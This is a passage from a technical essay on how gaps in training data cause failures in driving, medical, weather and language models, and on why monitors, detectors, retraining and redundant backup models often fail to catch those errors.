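| Not hazardous | A clear motorway that the developers have tested | An odd-looking bridge that nobody tested but the car handles well |
| Hazardous | Low sun that the developers know can blind the camera | A mirrored lorry that, unknown to anyone, the detector misses |

When a test reveals the mirrored lorry, the scenario becomes known, and a successful fix makes it non-hazardous. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), developers must evaluate the risk from known scenarios explicitly and use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. In the standard's diagram, the area of each category represents the number of scenarios, not their risk, so finding a thousand rare events may reduce risk less than fixing one common problem.

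The ISO standard's listed fixes include changing the system, restricting its functions and handing control back to the driver. For instance, a manufacturer might disable lane-keeping in heavy snow. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that the standard also requires a process for monitoring vehicles in the field, so the search for unknown hazards continues after release.

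By the rule of three, showing that unknown hazards cause fewer than one failure per 10 million kilometres takes 30 million failure-free kilometres, driven in conditions that match actual use. *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, from ASAM, an association that develops standards for the car industry, concludes that extensive virtual testing is necessary because nobody can run every scenario on real roads. It adds that the draft standard of the time did not explain how to combine simulation with test tracks and road driving.

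*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) makes a more basic criticism. Under ISO 21448, developers discover scenarios by repeated experiment, but the standard still depends on developers being able to write a complete enough specification before the vehicle goes into service. For a trained model, much of the specification is in the training data, so the standard in effect depends on the important gaps in that data already being closed.

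### Collecting and simulating missing cases

Most driving repeats situations the model has already learned, so more driving does not automatically improve coverage. Laura Major, chief executive of the robotaxi company Motional, said at the CES trade show in January 2026 that less than 1% of the data from its fleet is helpful, according to Tech Brew. Motional built a system called Omnitag to search its video, audio and laser recordings for the useful data. Such searches let engineers target specific gaps. If a car brakes late for someone on crutches, they can search the logs for recordings of similar people, have staff label them, and add them to the training set.

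There is good evidence that better coverage works once developers have found the gap. After Lin and colleagues retrained their monitor's path predictor on data with missing laser readings, the share of safety violations the monitor predicted rose from little more than half to nearly all.

Cooperation can help when each organisation sees only a few of the relevant cases. The National Academies describe federated learning, in which each hospital trains a model on its own patients and sends the model, but not the patient records, to a central service that combines the models. A hospital that sees two cases of a rare brain tumour a year can then benefit from cases seen elsewhere.

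Simulation can produce cases that are too rare or too dangerous to film. Engineers build a scene, such as a pedestrian stepping off a kerb, and vary the weather, light, clothing and walking speed. Ten settings for each of these four parameters give 10,000 versions. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) covers research on similar methods, which generate unknown unsafe scenarios by sampling parameters and combining features of traffic.

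A simulator may produce new combinations, but only of things its developers thought to include. If nobody has thought of a pedestrian in a mirrored costume, the simulator will not contain one. A model can also learn how things look in the simulator instead of how they look in reality. Valentin and colleagues found patterns in their runway model that responded to the colours of one particular simulator. Developers therefore need real examples to test on, even when most of the training examples are synthetic.

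### Relying on broader models

Some developers think that collecting rare cases one by one will never cover them all. Ed Olson, chief executive of the autonomous-vehicle company May Mobility, told Tech Brew that trying to collect every strange situation in advance works badly because there are so many that vehicles keep meeting new ones. A 16-year-old who has just finished driving lessons has seen very little but can reason about unfamiliar events. Olson expects a system that understands how the world works and how people behave to need far less data than one that relies on memorised examples, which he thinks would need hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

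He thinks general-purpose vision models are already fairly good at recognising odd objects, such as a disco ball that someone is carrying down the street. He considers predicting what people will do harder, and expects reasoning to matter most there. Jeremy Carlson, an analyst at S&P Global Mobility, similarly expects networks that handle the whole driving task to cope better with situations they have never seen. Carlson also considers simulation and synthetic data especially important because unusual situations are so hard to predict.

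Broad training plausibly closes many gaps at once. A model trained on pictures and descriptions of nearly every animal is less likely to misidentify a llama on the road. But Olson supports his case with an analogy rather than failure rates, and other evidence is mixed. Pawar and colleagues found many questions on which all the sampled answers from GPT-5.4, a very broadly trained model, had the same meaning and were wrong. Broad training also makes the remaining gaps harder to estimate, because Good–Turing requires a count of the kinds in the data, and hardly anyone can produce one for a collection drawn from much of the internet.

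### Retraining and continual learning

Most developers add new knowledge by retraining the model periodically, in roughly these steps:

1. Record cases from service, especially failures, complaints and inputs that a monitor rejected.
2. Establish the right answers, for example from a later biopsy or a second radiologist.
3. Add these cases to the old training data and train a new version.
4. Compare the new version with the old one on test cases that neither has seen.
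5. Release it to a small share of users and keep the old version ready in case of trouble.

Developers need to compare the old and new versions on individual cases as well as on average. Suppose the old version is right on 950 of 1,000 test cases and the new one on 960. The new version may have fixed 30 errors and introduced 20, which researchers call negative flips. If all 20 involve cyclists at dusk, the update has created a weakness there even though the overall score rose.

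Continual learning saves time by training the existing model on new data only. The danger is that the model loses old skills, because the training changes weights that those skills depend on and no old example is there to correct it. Engineers can mix in stored examples from earlier training. They can also penalise changes to important weights:

loss = loss on new data + λ Σ_i F_i (θ_i − θ̄_i)²

Here θ_i is a weight, θ̄_i is its earlier value, F_i estimates how much earlier skills depend on it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A third option is to freeze most of the network and train only the last part. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) observe in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* that the most successful continual-learning methods favour stability. But stability limits what the network can learn. If the frozen layers give an unfamiliar tumour and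 a harmless cyst the same internal numbers, training the last part cannot separate them.

### Adapting without correct answers

Both methods need labels, which can take months to obtain. Test-time adaptation needs no labels and updates the model as each batch of inputs arrives. The mildest form only recalculates the averages and spreads that the network uses to standardise its internal activations. This can help if fog has shifted those activations in the same direction. Another form, TENT, adjusts some weights to make the model's answers more confident. If the model gives an image a 60% probability of being a cat, TENT raises that figure whether or not the image shows a cat.

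Many methods use two copies of the model, a teacher and a student:

1. The teacher labels a new batch of inputs as well as it can.
2. The student adjusts its weights to agree with the teacher.
3. The teacher's weights θ_T move slightly towards the student's weights θ_S:

new θ_T = β θ_T + (1 − β) θ_S

A common value for β is 0.999. The slow movement should average out the student's mistakes, but it also erodes the teacher's original knowledge. The original weights make up about 37% of the teacher after 1,000 batches and less than 1% after 5,000. By then the teacher is almost entirely an average of past students trained on its own guesses, so a wrong label can lead to more wrong labels.

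Sójka and colleagues used ImageNet-C, a set of photographs damaged by noise, blur, weather and other changes, to measure the effect. They ran each method through the set once, then 20 times in a row, and compared the usual moving teacher with one whose weights never change. The student copies the teacher's answers in the consistency method, while in the contrastive method it learns to give two altered versions of the same photograph similar internal descriptions.

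| Method | Teacher | Accuracy over one pass | Average accuracy over 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | None | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| Consistency | Moving | 27.3% | 7.9% |
| Consistency | Fixed | 28.8% | 31.3% |
| Contrastive | Moving | 35.5% | 22.1% |
| Contrastive | Fixed | 35.4% | 36.9% |

On a single pass, the length researchers commonly test, every version appears to improve the model. Over 20 passes, the consistency method with a moving teacher did less than half as well as leaving the model unchanged. Slowing the teacher down only delayed the problem. In a related test, a slower teacher (β = 0.9999) beat the fixed teacher over 20 passes but did much worse than it over 100.

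A fixed teacher stops the errors from compounding, but it keeps its original gaps. This adaptation may therefore help a street-scene model in fog, but it cannot add "dog" to the model's list of labels.

In severe cases the model collapses and gives nearly every input one of a few labels. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, tested a method called ETA on long streams of inputs with slowly changing damage. It raised accuracy from 33.9% to 43.2% on the easiest streams, but lowered it from 1.3% to 0.3% on the hardest, where the model most needed help.

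One remedy is to restore the original weights at fixed intervals, which raised ETA's accuracy on the hardest streams to 9.8% but also discards anything useful the model has learned. Lim and colleagues instead reset only when the model's answers become more concentrated on a few labels than they were recently, and they start with the layers nearest the output, where the damage begins. This raised accuracy to 17.1%, or 22.2% when combined with a better adaptation method. The improvement is large, but the model still gets nearly four in five images wrong, which makes it too inaccurate to use. The method may also reset the model unnecessarily when the stream really does contain only a few kinds of object, although unnecessary resets did little harm in their experiments.

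Adaptation does not always lead to collapse. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) tested three methods, including TENT, on 256 batches with six kinds of damage and found no lasting decline. TENT's accuracy on Gaussian noise rose from 74.4% to 76.4% when the noise returned after 160 batches of other damage. This is encouraging for short periods of use, but 256 batches is far fewer than the 110,000 over which Lim and colleagues followed some models. Language models can also deteriorate. In *CTTA-T* (2025), all the existing methods lost accuracy over long sequences of difficult text tasks. The paper's own method stayed roughly stable, but took up to about a third more time per item than a model without adaptation.

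### Monitoring a model that keeps changing

Adaptation also interferes with monitors. Suppose a monitor rejects answers with a confidence below 70% because the original model was often wrong below that level. TENT raises confidence over time, so the monitor accepts some answers it would have rejected before, even if accuracy has not improved.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, developed an alarm that allows for this and needs no labels from service. It relies on 1,000 labelled cases from before deployment:

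1. Choose an uncertainty threshold that best separates the original model's right and wrong answers on the 1,000 cases.
2. After each update, run the changed model on the same cases and choose a new threshold.
3. Measure the share of live cases whose uncertainty exceeds the current threshold.
4. Subtract the share of the labelled cases that the original model got right but the original threshold flagged. For ordinary classification errors, the result is a lower bound on the live error rate.
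5. Subtract a margin for chance, and raise the alarm if the result is still too far above the original error rate.

For example, suppose the threshold originally flags 10% of the labelled cases, made up of 6% that the model got wrong and 4% that it got right. If the monitor now flags an average of 25% of live cases, it subtracts the 4% and estimates that the model is wrong on at least 21% of live cases.

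In most tests, Schirmer and colleagues allowed the error rate to rise by five percentage points and capped the chance of ever raising a false alarm at 20%. Under strong image noise, the alarm went off within 25 batches for every adaptation method. It stayed silent on ordinary photographs, and on satellite images where errors increased but remained within the limit. The researchers also deliberately made a model collapse by adapting it far too fast. The model soon gave every image the same label, and the alarm went off shortly afterwards. The alarm probably worked because the collapsed model also failed on the labelled cases, so the monitor set a threshold that flagged nearly everything.

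The guarantee depends on an assumption that engineers can check only with labels collected after deployment. Roughly, the monitor must not wrongly flag many more correct answers than it did on the original data, unless it also misses enough wrong ones to compensate. Uncertainty worked poorly for methods that adapt only the network's last layer, so the researchers had to use a distance measure for those. They also warn that the alarm may come too late where delay is harmful.

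The alarm is also limited in catching errors from training-data gaps, because it tracks an average over all cases. The model could give only wrong answers for a patient group that makes up 0.1% of admissions without noticeably moving that average. If the model is confident about those answers, the monitor does not count them at all.

### Updating medical models within approved limits

Models that change are particularly difficult for medical regulators. A company that finds a gap in an approved device should fix it, but the fixed model differs slightly from the one the regulator examined. In the United States, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness generally requires a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

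Congress created an alternative in December 2022, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes future changes when it first applies, and if the FDA authorises the plan, it can make those changes without applying again. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out three parts:

- A description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make, and whether software or people will carry them out.
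- A protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each change, with pass marks fixed in advance.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the protocol keeps those risks under control.

The FDA issued the current version of this guidance in August 2025. It is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from its authorised plan can face legal action.

One hypothetical example in the 2024 text directly repairs a training-data gap. The developers of software that recommends ventilator settings had too little data on patients with a particular condition. Their plan allows them to retrain the model for those patients once they have the data, and to release it if it passes the agreed tests. If they have to judge the new model against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol, they probably need a new submission.

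In another example, software warns of instability in intensive-care patients. Its plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as the model's ability to detect instability stays within an agreed margin. After retraining, the model can also predict instability before it starts. The manufacturer cannot advertise this ability without a new submission, because the plan did not include tests for it. Adding patients from outside the device's intended population also requires a new review.

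These limits make the plans best suited to gaps that the manufacturer already suspects. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will respond to previously unknown high-risk patient groups, and whether they can return devices to an earlier version. But a manufacturer that discovers an unforeseen problem may still need a new submission before it can release the fix.

The FDA will also consider plans for automatic updates, and suggests that manufacturers limit how far such updates can go. Test-time adaptation would fit awkwardly within this system. A manufacturer can test a yearly update on labelled scans from several hospitals before releasing it, but a model that changes after every batch is already in use on patients by the time anyone could run the same test.

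## Does a training-data gap leave anything for a monitor to detect?

Some gaps leave a strong signal and others leave none. For each of the six kinds of gap, the table shows what an input monitor, a predictor of the model's errors, and a guard that enforces a safety rule can detect.

| Kind of gap | Input monitor | Error predictor | Safety-rule guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| New kind of object (a dog in the road) | Good signal if the object looks unlike the training data, weak if it resembles a known kind | Some, if the network's activity is unusual or its answers vary | Good if a separate sensor detects an obstacle |
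| Changed conditions (fog) | Usually strong, though the model may still be right | Often some, but the fog can disturb the predictor too | Good if the rule limits visibility and something measures it |
| Rare case that looks ordinary (a tumour like a cyst) | Little or none | Little without labelled examples | None without another test |
| Under-represented group (dark skin) | Some, if the group looks different | Some, if developers have labelled results for the group | Only if someone records the group |
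| Missing variable (kidney function) | None | Only an average risk | Only if the guard has the missing measurement |
| Misleading cue (the portable X-ray mark) | None in a single image | Little, because the model is confident | None without an independent diagnosis |

A monitor computes its output from the input, so two patients with identical records get the same result, even if the recommended dose suits one and endangers the other. If the dose is dangerous for the 5% of these patients who have weak kidneys, the best possible error predictor assigns a 5% risk to every patient with that record, and the hospital can withhold the recommendation from all of them or from none.

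The misleading cue also can't be detected from a single image. At a hospital that X-rays everyone with a portable machine, each image carries the same mark as thousands of training images, even though the link between the mark and serious illness has changed.

Skin tone is visible in a photograph, so a monitor could detect it. But a monitor that rejects photographs of dark skin as unfamiliar also denies those patients the service.

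### What a perfect detector would miss

A monitor that recognised every unfamiliar input would still miss some of the model's errors. In the simulation by Guérin and colleagues, a perfect detector of unfamiliar images usually missed more than 7% of the errors when those images showed new kinds of object, and a larger share when conditions changed.

The missed errors are all on familiar inputs. If a share π of inputs is unfamiliar, and the model's error rate is e_u on those and e_f on familiar ones, a perfect detector catches this share of the errors:

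π e_u / (π e_u + (1 − π) e_f)

One network that Guérin and colleagues used was wrong on 6.3% of ordinary test photographs. The next table applies the formula to that network, using its measured error rates on brightened copies of those photographs.

| Unfamiliar images | Error rate on them | Errors caught if half of all images are unfamiliar | Errors caught if one in ten is |
|---|---|---|---|
| New kinds of object | 100% | 94% | 64% |
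| Brightness × 4 | 62% | 91% | 52% |
| Brightness × 3 | 45% | 88% | 44% |
| Brightness × 2 | 20% | 76% | 26% |

The error rate is also the share of rejections that are justified. At double brightness, four out of five rejections discard a right answer.

### When familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap

A perfect detector may also be impossible to build. Suppose a monitor for a scan classifier can measure only the size of a lump. The training data contained cysts but no tumours, and the sizes overlap:

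| Size | Share of cysts | Share of tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% | 10% |
| Medium | 30% | 30% |
| Large | 10% | 60% |

If the monitor rejects large lumps, it catches 60% of the tumours but also rejects 10% of the cysts. If it rejects medium lumps as well, it catches 90% of the tumours but rejects 40% of the cysts. It can catch every tumour only by rejecting every scan. More training data would only make the figures in the cyst column more precise.

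The monitor's designers also lack the tumour column, so they cannot tell which rule is best. If both kinds of mistake count equally, the best rule rejects nothing when 5% of lumps are tumours and rejects large lumps when 30% are. If the unseen tumour were a different type that is usually small, the best rule might reject small lumps instead. The training data are identical in all three cases.

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) call detection learnable if some method, given enough familiar examples, comes as close as desired to the best available rule, whatever unfamiliar inputs turn up. They proved that, except in trivial cases, detection is not learnable if familiar and unfamiliar inputs may overlap in any way. A similar result holds for AUROC, which measures how well a method ranks inputs by strangeness, so doing without a threshold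 does not avoid the problem.

Fang and colleagues proved that even without overlap, detection can be unlearnable if the available rules have limited complexity. They measure complexity by VC dimension, the largest number of points that the rules can divide into two groups in every possible way. A finite VC dimension is normally enough to make ordinary classification learnable, but it is not enough for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

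For ordinary fully connected networks with no overlap, they found that detection is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but that helps little in practice because the number of possible 32-by-32-pixel colour images has more than 7,000 digits.

Fang and colleagues give a more useful condition, which they call compatibility. It requires a single rule to come close to the best possible performance both on familiar inputs and on every unfamiliar source that might occur. If inputs are bounded and there are finitely many possible sources of familiar data, detection is learnable exactly when this condition holds. The excess error then shrinks at a rate of nearly 1/√n for n examples, so halving it takes roughly four times as much data.

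Fang and colleagues argue that detection can still succeed when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. They also argue that their results support methods such as softmax confidence, ODIN and the energy score in suitable conditions, but they advise against expecting one method to work everywhere.

### Conditions that make detection possible

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, distinguished two meanings of "learnable". In the stronger sense, developers can calculate in advance how many examples they need for a given error rate. In the weaker sense, some finite number is always enough, but it depends on the data, and developers can't put an upper limit on it beforehand.

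| Assumption about the inputs | Weaker sense | Stronger sense |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap | No | No |
| They are more than a known distance apart | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum width |
| They do not overlap, and the density of one group varies smoothly within known limits | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum width |
| They do not overlap, and the familiar region is convex (has no dents or holes) | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
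| As in the previous row, and the familiar data have a density | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions |

The first row is a stronger negative result than that of Fang and colleagues because it holds no matter how complex the rules are. It also disproves their conjecture that a finite VC dimension would be enough whenever a perfect rule exists. Suppose every number between 0 and 1 is familiar except one. No finite sample identifies the exception, and a monitor that accepts nearly all the familiar numbers will almost certainly accept it too.

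Garov and Chaudhuri also proved that, if a share α of inputs is unfamiliar, no method can guarantee an error rate below α(1 − α) in every case where familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. When 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, that limit is 9%, compared with an error rate of 10% for a monitor that accepts everything.

The result changes if every unfamiliar input is known to be more than a distance τ from every familiar one. The monitor can then safely accept anything within τ of a training example, and the accepted inputs gradually cover the familiar region as more examples arrive. Existing nearest-neighbour monitors work on much the same principle.

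Covering a region can still take an enormous number of examples. Dividing each side into ten parts gives 100 cells in two dimensions and 10 billion in ten dimensions. The internal descriptions that monitors use often have hundreds of dimensions, although real data usually occupy a small part of that space.

### Whether detectors ask the wrong question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that most detectors rely on a classifier that has learned only to separate its own categories. These detectors measure whether the classifier's internal activity is unusual or whether it is uncertain between labels, which is different from measuring whether the input came from a new source.

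In one test, the researchers trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network had learned no features that separate dogs from cats, because its task did not require any. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The pixels contained a difference that a person would see at once, but the network's final representation had lost almost all of it.

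A classifier's uncertainty can be a misleading sign that an image is unfamiliar. Classifiers are often uncertain about familiar photographs that contain several objects, and they are not uncertain about some unfamiliar images. Li and colleagues tested 14 image models with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. On average, detectors based on the models' outputs accepted more than 60% of the unfamiliar images as familiar.

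The researchers also examined the usual remedies:

- **Larger models.** They trained a simple classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar images to estimate how well any detector could do with a model's features. Even with a very large vision model, its AUROC fell more than five percentage points short of perfect on a difficult set.
- **Training on unfamiliar examples.** A network trained to be uncertain about a collection of outside images detected most new kinds of object better. Its accuracy on familiar objects in changed conditions fell by more than 10%.
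- **An extra "anything else" category.** The researchers trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. It recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but had trouble with hamsters and mice.
- **Measuring disagreement between plausible models.** More familiar data makes the plausible models agree, so their disagreement falls even though unfamiliar inputs still exist.

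Estimating how common different inputs are does not solve the problem either. Suppose familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar inputs follow one centred on 2, both with standard deviation 1. An accurate model of the familiar inputs rates −2 and 2 as equally rare, although 2 is much more likely to be unfamiliar. Ranking inputs by this rarity gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far below 0, rates larger numbers as rarer and gives 0.92.

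This evidence is strong against relying on a classifier's own features to detect near misses, but weaker against monitoring in general. The limit that Li and colleagues call irreducible comes from a linear classifier, and a more complex one might extract more from the same features. A separate network or sensor might also retain differences that the main model discards.

Their standard also differs from the one a safety engineer needs. When the goal is to identify new sources, rejecting a familiar but ambiguous photograph counts as a mistake, but it may be useful if the model often gets such photographs wrong. Accepting an unusual image counts as a mistake too, but it does no harm if the model labels it correctly. The two standards agree on images of new kinds of object, because the model always gets these wrong.

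Li and colleagues recommend deciding first whether a system should detect a change or cope with it. A hospital, for example, may want a classifier to work on images from a new scanner rather than reject them. To detect changes, Li and colleagues call for methods that estimate the probability that an input came from a different source.

### A weather model without strong storms

Researchers seldom know exactly what a model's training data lacked. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) deliberately created a gap when training FourCastNet, an AI weather model, on weather records from 1979 to 2015. For one version, they removed every record with a tropical air pressure below 988 hectopascals, which excluded roughly all cyclones of Category 3 or above. For a control version, they removed the same number of records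 at random but kept the strong storms.

The researchers trained five copies of each version and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. Each copy made 51 forecasts per storm from slightly different starting conditions. The control version predicted the storms' development fairly well but tended to make them too weak. The version trained without strong storms rarely predicted pressures much below 980 hectopascals, while the real storms fell below 970. When its forecasts began with an already strong storm, it predicted that the storm would weaken.

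For Hurricane Lee in 2023, all 255 forecasts from the restricted version kept the pressure above 980 hPa. They showed a Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5 one, and nothing in them indicated an error.

Several common checks would have missed this. The restricted version was about as accurate as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong ones. For Hurricane Lee, disagreement among its forecasts would not have revealed the danger, because none came close to the real intensity.

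Checking the forecasts against a physical rule would not have isolated the problem either. In a real cyclone, the pressure and wind fields approximately balance. Sun and colleagues found that both versions of the model, including the one trained on all the data, broke this balance within about 200 kilometres of the storm's centre, so an alarm based on it would have gone off for both.

An input monitor could have caught some of these failures. Once a storm was strong, its pressure was lower than any tropical pressure in the restricted training data, so a range check would have rejected it. The allowed range would have had to depend on location, because storms outside the tropics had equally low pressures. The check would still have accepted forecasts that began a day before the storm crossed the limit, when conditions were ordinary and a warning would have been most useful.

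The gap mattered less when Sun and colleagues removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, because the model learned something from storms elsewhere. A model trained without strong storms from the western Pacific matched the one trained on the full data for 3 of 13 storms there. A monitor that rejected every forecast of a strong storm in that region would have discarded some useful ones.

FourCastNet is an older model, and newer ones do better on cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared two newer models, FGN and GenCast, with the European weather centre's physics-based forecasts on 41 storms from 2025. FGN forecast location better than the centre for about 90% of the storms, and GenCast did so for 78%. Both models underestimated peak winds, and the spread of their forecasts did not match the actual uncertainty. Neither had strong storms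 withheld from training, so these results do not show how they would handle the training-data gap that Sun and colleagues studied.

Good average performance can also hide a natural gap. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather, another AI model, predicted cyclone tracks from 2020 to 2024 better overall than conventional models but did worse on rare storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

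### Hidden subgroups in medical images

In medicine, a single label can hide a gap in the training data. "Lung cancer", for example, covers solid and subsolid tumours, both in the centre of the lung and at its edges. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subgroups within such labels.

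Poor performance on a small subgroup is easy to miss in an average. Suppose a classifier finds 92% of solid tumours but only 72% of subsolid ones. If subsolid tumours make up 5% of cases, it still finds 91% of tumours overall. Images of subsolid tumours may lie well within the range of the training data, in which case an input monitor is unlikely to reject them.

The 2019 paper describes three ways to look for hidden subgroups. Experts can add more detailed labels and measure the model's performance on each subgroup, inspect the model's errors for patterns, or use an algorithm to group similar cases. All three use cases with known diagnoses, either before the model is in use or alongside its use, and do not give a running monitor the correct diagnosis for a new scan.

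Dividing results by age, sex or hospital helps only if the records contain the relevant difference. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that failures in medical imaging do not always follow the categories developers have recorded. Methods that improve a model's performance on its worst-performing group usually require group labels, or at least enough information to approximate the groups.

*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) describes a related problem, in which small differences in how machines take images can reduce accuracy without triggering alarms based on distance. Searching the network's activity for groups of errors may also fail, because training encourages the network to ignore differences such as scanner settings. The network can lose the evidence of a scanner problem, just as Li and colleagues' classifier lost the difference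 between dogs and cats.

### Language-model errors that repeat

Semantic entropy and similar checks rely on a language model giving different answers when it is wrong. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors where this does not happen. They called an error self-consistent if the model's standard answer was wrong and 15 further answers, sampled with some randomness, all had the same meaning.

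Across nine models from the Qwen and Llama families, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors. The number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Tan and colleagues then tested several detection methods on four models and two sets of questions:

| Method | AUROC on inconsistent errors | AUROC on self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
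| Classifier reading the model's activity | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same, with a second model's activity added | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy did worse than guessing on most of the self-consistent errors. This partly follows from the definition, since fifteen answers with the same meaning have zero entropy, the lowest possible score. Correct answers that vary slightly in meaning score higher, so the method ranks the error as more trustworthy. The classifier results are more informative because they suggest that the model's internal activity also contains less evidence of these errors.

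Tan and colleagues trained and tested the classifiers in the table on the same set of questions. When they trained the classifiers on one set and tested them on the other, the AUROC for self-consistent errors fell to between 0.69 and 0.79. A second model helped there too, as long as it did not share the first model's error.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found that more than 68% of one group of errors by instruction-trained models persisted across ten attempts. Among answers in which the models had at least 95% confidence, checking whether repeated answers agreed gave AUROCs of 0.535 and 0.516 for two models, where 0.5 is chance. The spread of word probabilities in the final layer did better, at 0.686 and 0.732, so some uncertainty remained even when the answers did not vary.

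Rephrasing the question reveals more errors than repeating it. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes wrong answers that some rephrasing corrects from wrong answers that persist however the question is phrased. The persistent errors are difficult to detect and the hardest to correct, even when the model receives outside information. The paper calls them "confabulations", though Farquhar and colleagues used that term for answers that vary arbitrarily.

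Asking a model to check its own work may not help either. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, asked ten models to produce something with a particular property, then judge whether it had that property. Models that agreed with themselves more often also tended to repeat more clinical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. Ten models are too few to establish a cause, but the result is a reason not to treat self-agreement as evidence of accuracy.

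It is also unclear how many of these errors come from gaps in training data. Tan and colleagues suggest that the causes may include common misconceptions in the data and biases from later training. A misconception that appears thousands of times is well represented in the data, so a monitor that flags unfamiliar questions would probably miss it.

### What additional information can reveal

The theorems concern guarantees against every unfamiliar source their assumptions allow. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work because real data are more orderly than the worst cases. Fog and heavy noise are examples of these more orderly cases, and a very simple monitor rejected every runway image with added noise. A detector without a universal guarantee can still be useful for the problems an operator expects.

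A monitor can also examine many inputs together. In the earlier example, 10% of cysts were large, compared with 60% of tumours. If tumours make up a tenth of all lumps, about 150 of every 1,000 lumps will be large, up from 100 when all lumps were cysts. Chance alone would usually change the count by only about 10, so the increase is easy to detect, even though the size of a single lump is weak evidence of whether it is a tumour.

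The same method could detect the misleading X-ray mark, because the share of marked images would jump at the new hospital. But it cannot identify which patients are at risk, and it needs enough cases to confirm a change. It also fails if the unfamiliar cases have the same mix of visible features as the familiar ones.

In those situations, the system needs an additional measurement, such as the blood test for kidney function or a laser that detects an animal the camera's classifier has no label for. The monitor then changes from m(x) to m(x, z), where z is the added measurement, and cases that overlap in x may separate in z.

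Outside records can also expose errors in the training data. Chalumeau and colleagues point out that ERA5, the reconstruction of past weather that many AI models learn from, underestimates the strongest cyclone winds. A model can match ERA5 closely and still predict winds that are too weak. Comparing its predictions with separate storm records reveals the error.

Those records can also help fill the gap. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a model trained on both general atmospheric data and a dedicated cyclone database. It forecast intensity better than specialised regional models did, despite its much coarser resolution. The large-scale weather data contained more information about storm strength than forecasters had recognised, and training on the cyclone records allowed the model to learn it.

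An extra source helps only if it provides information the first one lacks. A second scan of the same kind may also make the tumour look like a harmless cyst, while a biopsy can tell a tumour from a cyst. But a biopsy is invasive and takes time, so doctors cannot use it to check every scan.

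## Do backup models fail on the same inputs?

One way to get more information is to run another model on the same input. Engineers have long used spare components in hardware, a practice called redundancy. If one of three flight computers breaks, the other two can outvote it.

The case for doing the same with trained models starts from simple arithmetic. Suppose three models are each wrong on a share p of inputs, and their errors are independent, so one model's error makes the others' no more likely. The majority is wrong if two or three of them are wrong:

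3p²(1 − p) + p³

If p is 5%, the result is about 0.7%, so adding two ordinary backups removes roughly six out of seven errors. This doesn't require anyone to find the gaps in the training data, define what counts as an unfamiliar input or label past mistakes.

Now suppose that 3 of those 5 percentage points come from inputs on which all three models fail, such as scans of a tumour that none of their training sets contained. Each model is also wrong on about 2% of the other inputs, for reasons of its own. Voting removes most of these separate errors but none of the shared ones, so the majority is wrong about 3.1% of the time. Adding more models hardly helps:

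| Number of models | Majority wrong if errors are independent | Majority wrong if 3 points are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 3.1% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 3.0% |
| 9 | 0.003% | 3.0% |

These shared errors are common-mode failures. A backup's value therefore depends much more on how many errors it shares with the main model than on how many backups there are.

### Programs written by separate teams

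Software engineers faced this problem long before they used neural networks. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and the system votes on the results. The method can be very reliable only if the programs fail independently.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked 27 students at two universities to each write, working separately, a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran every program on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a carefully checked 28th program.

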